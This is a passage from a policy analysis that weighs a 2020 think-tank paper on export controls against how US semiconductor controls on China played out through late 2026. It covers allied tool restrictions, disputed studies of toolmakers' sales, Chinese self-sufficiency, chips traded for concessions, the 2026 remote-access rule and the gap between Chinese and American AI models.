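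Rasser and Wolf expected that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines "in a matter of months". Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023. Engineers who were not US persons could go on servicing machines in China, and the allies did not seem to be discussing any limits on them. Foreign companies might also remove American technology from their products to escape the rule. Nvidia had already found a way round the chip limits with the A800, announced in November, which had computing performance similar to its restricted A100 but exchanged data at a rate below the threshold. Rasser and Wolf also worried that China would try to corner the market for older 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and some weapons. They thought China was unlikely to cut off rare earth exports, because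 that would be highly escalatory.

Less than a month later, CNAS carried a more critical view of the same decision, War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023), which called the rule a "risky gamble" that had begun without the support of any other country. A major South Korean firm had described the controls as "painful", and European officials had rebuked Washington for dictating export policy. The article accepts that China could not develop equivalents in the short term. But it warns that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time, and that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to sell China what American firms no longer could, unless their governments adopted similar controls. It advised aligning controls with other producers first where such sales were most likely.

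This was very close to what Rasser had written in 2020. He still agreed that allied controls were "imperative", so the remaining dispute was about whether to act before getting them. Under Wolf's test from August 2020, a unilateral control can work while the item is not widely available elsewhere. The American tools met that condition in October 2022, but would no longer meet it once Tokyo Electron or ASM International had a substitute on sale. Acting first therefore made sense only if the allies followed quickly. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told a CNAS event in late October that he expected a deal in the near term, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later said it could take up to nine months. That might have been too long, given Rasser and Wolf's estimate of how fast the substitutes could arrive.

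### Did the paper influence the rule?

The rule's treatment of tools resembles Rasser's advice, but officials could have gotten the idea elsewhere. Khan and Flynn published it eight months before his paper and took it directly to a Commerce Department committee. The government had been pressing the Dutch over ASML's machines since at least 2019, before any of these proposals appeared.

Rasser's testimony has a better-documented link to policymaking than the paper does. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the July 2020 hearing, said the witnesses' evidence would help inform a subcommittee report on how to compete with China. But he said this more than four months before "Rethinking Export Controls" came out, and he was referring to work by Congress, not BIS. An Air Force office paid for *Taking the Helm*, which shows that part of the government wanted such advice but not that the Commerce Department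 used it. BIS cites no think-tank work in the preamble to the October rule. This is only weak evidence against influence, because the preamble is a legal justification and relies on statutes, earlier rules and an intelligence assessment.

People connected with the CNAS project joined the Biden administration. Ely Ratner became an assistant secretary of defense, Elizabeth Rosenberg an assistant secretary of the Treasury, and Peter Harrell a White House official working on international economics. They could have taken the project's ideas with them, including Rasser's, but their appointments do not show that they did. The content of the October 2022 rule is also evidence against Rasser's paper having had a strong influence on it. His most distinctive advice was to keep selling chips to China and to restrict tools only together with the allies, and the administration followed neither part.

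## Have the report's warnings come true?

Several of the report's warnings have come true. The Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking tools within a year, but their weaker rules let their companies keep selling some of what American firms could not. China also pushed harder to replace American tools. Rasser warned of lost sales too, but these are harder to find because American toolmakers' revenue from China kept growing. In 2025 the US government traded controls for concessions, which he had advised against.

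### The allies

The United States acted alone in October 2022, betting that the Netherlands and Japan would impose their own controls before Dutch and Japanese companies could replace the American tools. Both countries agreed in principle to do so in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool that July. In September the Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a layer of water and are one generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines.

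*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) describes the gaps these rules left. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had a close equivalent of the US Entity List. Dutch and Japanese companies could keep engineers at Chinese factories that Americans could no longer support. South Korea, Israel and Germany, which also make chipmaking tools, adopted no similar controls. Talks on a full agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly broke down over tools for memory chips and less advanced processors.

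The allied rules still let ASML sell many immersion machines to China. They kept only its most advanced immersion machines out of the country altogether. Certain Chinese companies could not buy the less advanced ones, but most others could. ASML sold about 70 percent of its immersion machines to Chinese customers in 2024, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

On 2 December 2024, BIS tried to close some of the gaps by adding 140 organisations to the Entity List and extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools from other countries. Certain machines built in South Korea or Singapore now needed an American licence for export to China if they contained even one chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including the two most important foreign suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands. Allied governments had reportedly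 refused to help enforce a wider rule, and BIS probably did not want to risk the cooperation it already had.

The MATCH Act, which members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence bill, would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line with Washington's. After that, the United States would restrict their toolmakers itself. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill went "way too far". He said that if it passed, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). This was a marked change of tone, because the Netherlands had tightened its own controls several times since 2023.

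Rasser's warning that the United States could rarely succeed alone looks right so far. Negotiations led allies to adopt real restrictions, but four years after the October rule, their controls still did not match the American ones.

### Did American toolmakers lose sales?

Two late-2024 studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reached different conclusions. Reinsch, the former Commerce official who had contributed to the CNAS project, and his co-authors found that the controls were driving American tools out of Chinese factories. Gregory Allen, who directed CSIS's AI centre, disputed much of this in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Two American equipment companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the first study, and the RAND Corporation supported the second.

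Reinsch and colleagues relied on public data and industry interviews. Several American toolmakers said they had quickly lost business in China to firms from third countries. An investor in YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had told the *Financial Times* that the company used Chinese tools where it could and otherwise looked for non-US suppliers. Another person described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American parts and advertising its machines as not subject to US rules. The firm remains unnamed, but Rasser had predicted this kind of redesign in 2020.

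The study's best statistical evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found in April 2024 that affected American companies' revenue fell 8.6 percent after export controls. Non-American firms that sold to the targeted Chinese companies earned more. The interviews are weaker evidence because toolmakers have an interest in looser rules. The study also acknowledges that little public data exists on how much business has moved to third countries.

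Allen took his figures from the financial reports of the world's six largest toolmakers. The revenue of the three American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimates. ASML and the two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than elsewhere. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to TrendForce. That year China accounted for 36 percent of revenue at both Applied Materials and ASML and as much as 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

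Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. If Chinese factories doubled their spending on tools from $100 million to $200 million while the American share fell from 50 to 40 percent, American sales would rise from $50 million to $80 million. Had the share stayed at 50 percent, they would have reached $100 million. Allen's figures rule out a collapse in American sales, but they cannot show how much faster those sales would have grown without the controls.

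The growth in foreign companies' sales is also ambiguous. China's share of ASML's revenue more than doubled after 2022, but ASML was mostly not replacing American sales, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. Tokyo Electron is a more likely case of backfilling, because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research.

Stockpiling makes the sales figures even harder to interpret. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules and bought tools early. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International said Chinese customers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. The controls may therefore have raised sales for a few years and lowered them afterwards, in which case figures that stop in 2024 would miss most of the loss.

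Allen did find one clear harm to the United States, which was that American toolmakers shifted production abroad. In 2016, the three American companies' sales in China were 1.1 times the value of all such tools exported there from the United States, so nearly all the tools they sold in China came from American soil. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which means that roughly two-thirds came from factories elsewhere. Industry sources told him that much of the early shift was meant to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. Chorzempa had warned the CNAS project in 2020 that firms would move production in this way.

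### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

Estimates of how much of its equipment China makes for itself vary widely, even for the same year:

| Measure | Period | Chinese toolmakers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Value of equipment bought in China (Allen) | 2023 | 9.6% |
| The same market, as estimated by the research firm Bernstein (cited by Allen) | 2023 | 15% |
| "Localization rate" (Reinsch and colleagues) | 2022 | 21% |
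| "Localization rate" (Reinsch and colleagues) | 2023 | 40% |
| Equipment tenders from Chinese foundries (Huatai Securities, cited by Reinsch and colleagues) | January to August 2023 | 47% |

Allen's figure is a share of dollars spent, so the expensive lithography machines that China cannot make lower it. The higher figures may give more weight to the number of tools or orders. They make China look closer to self-sufficiency than it was, but the near doubling in one year is still striking. The Chinese government kept pressing chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it was telling them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

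Beijing wanted to make its own chipmaking equipment long before the controls. In 2015 it published a plan to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips domestically before 2020, and to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, which grew very quickly from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off a boom, that growth should have sped up. He adds that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them without any American controls.

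But comparing the years before and after October 2022 misses part of the effect of US controls. In both studies, the turning point is April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. In 2019, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones. Allen accepts that the controls made China more determined, but he disputes that determination alone made it progress faster, since the later rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

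Chip production gives some support to both sides. In 2023 SMIC surprised US officials by using older lithography machines to make a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In December 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had improved that process for Huawei's Kirin 9030 chip, but that it still fell well short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC of Taiwan had used since 2020. The same month Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

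*Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that the controls have "significantly set back" China's production of AI chips. Even Reinsch and colleagues, who want fewer unilateral controls, call ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines a prime example of what export controls can do. That example fits Rasser's view that controls work best at a chokepoint. China has made the most progress with tools that several countries can supply and the least in lithography, which also fits his warning about indigenization. But lithography machines are hard to build, which would explain some of that pattern even without controls.

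### Controls as bargaining chips

Rasser wrote that controls should not be a tactic for winning concessions. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In May the administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China. By then the two governments were arguing over China's curbs on exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. In July, after China agreed to ease those curbs, Washington lifted the software restrictions and said it would license the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of the deal over magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

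China soon used the same tactic. At the end of September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, and in October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. Rasser and Wolf had thought China was unlikely to cut off rare earths, but the threat alone was enough to get an American control suspended.

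In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent cut. In January 2026 BIS accordingly replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review, provided that the seller met certain conditions. For example, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and the total computing performance of a company's shipments to China could not exceed half that of its shipments to American customers. These conditions had some security purpose, but the payment had none, and it made the controls harder to defend to the Dutch, whom Washington was asking to give up sales for security.

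The next major rule was stricter. Rasser and Wolf had pointed out in 2022 that Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

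BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there were too likely to pass them on. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

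The new rule closes a gap, so it has a plausible security purpose. It could also serve as leverage, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge licences for the data centres case by case and can become stricter or more lenient without changing the rule's text. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the 2025 trade talks, but that does not prove the rule was a bargaining move.

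Beijing treated the new control as a breach of its understandings with Washington. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said it departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat came days before another summit between Trump and Xi (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Beijing might have objected to any new control, but after the deals of 2025 it could also accuse Washington of breaking its word.

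Congress is trying to limit what the president can trade away. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the measures needed before they could go into the package. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

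### Chinese AI models

The CNAS paper made no prediction about AI, but slowing China's AI development became one of the main purposes of the chip controls. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Such a small gap suggests that the controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them Chinese models might have matched or surpassed American ones. Chinese companies have also had access to American chips throughout, including chips they bought before the bans, weaker versions that Washington allowed, and chips they rented abroad.

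Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released. Benchmark scores do not measure how many people or automated agents each country's chips can serve at once, and a chip shortage could limit that number in China even if its best model were as good as America's.
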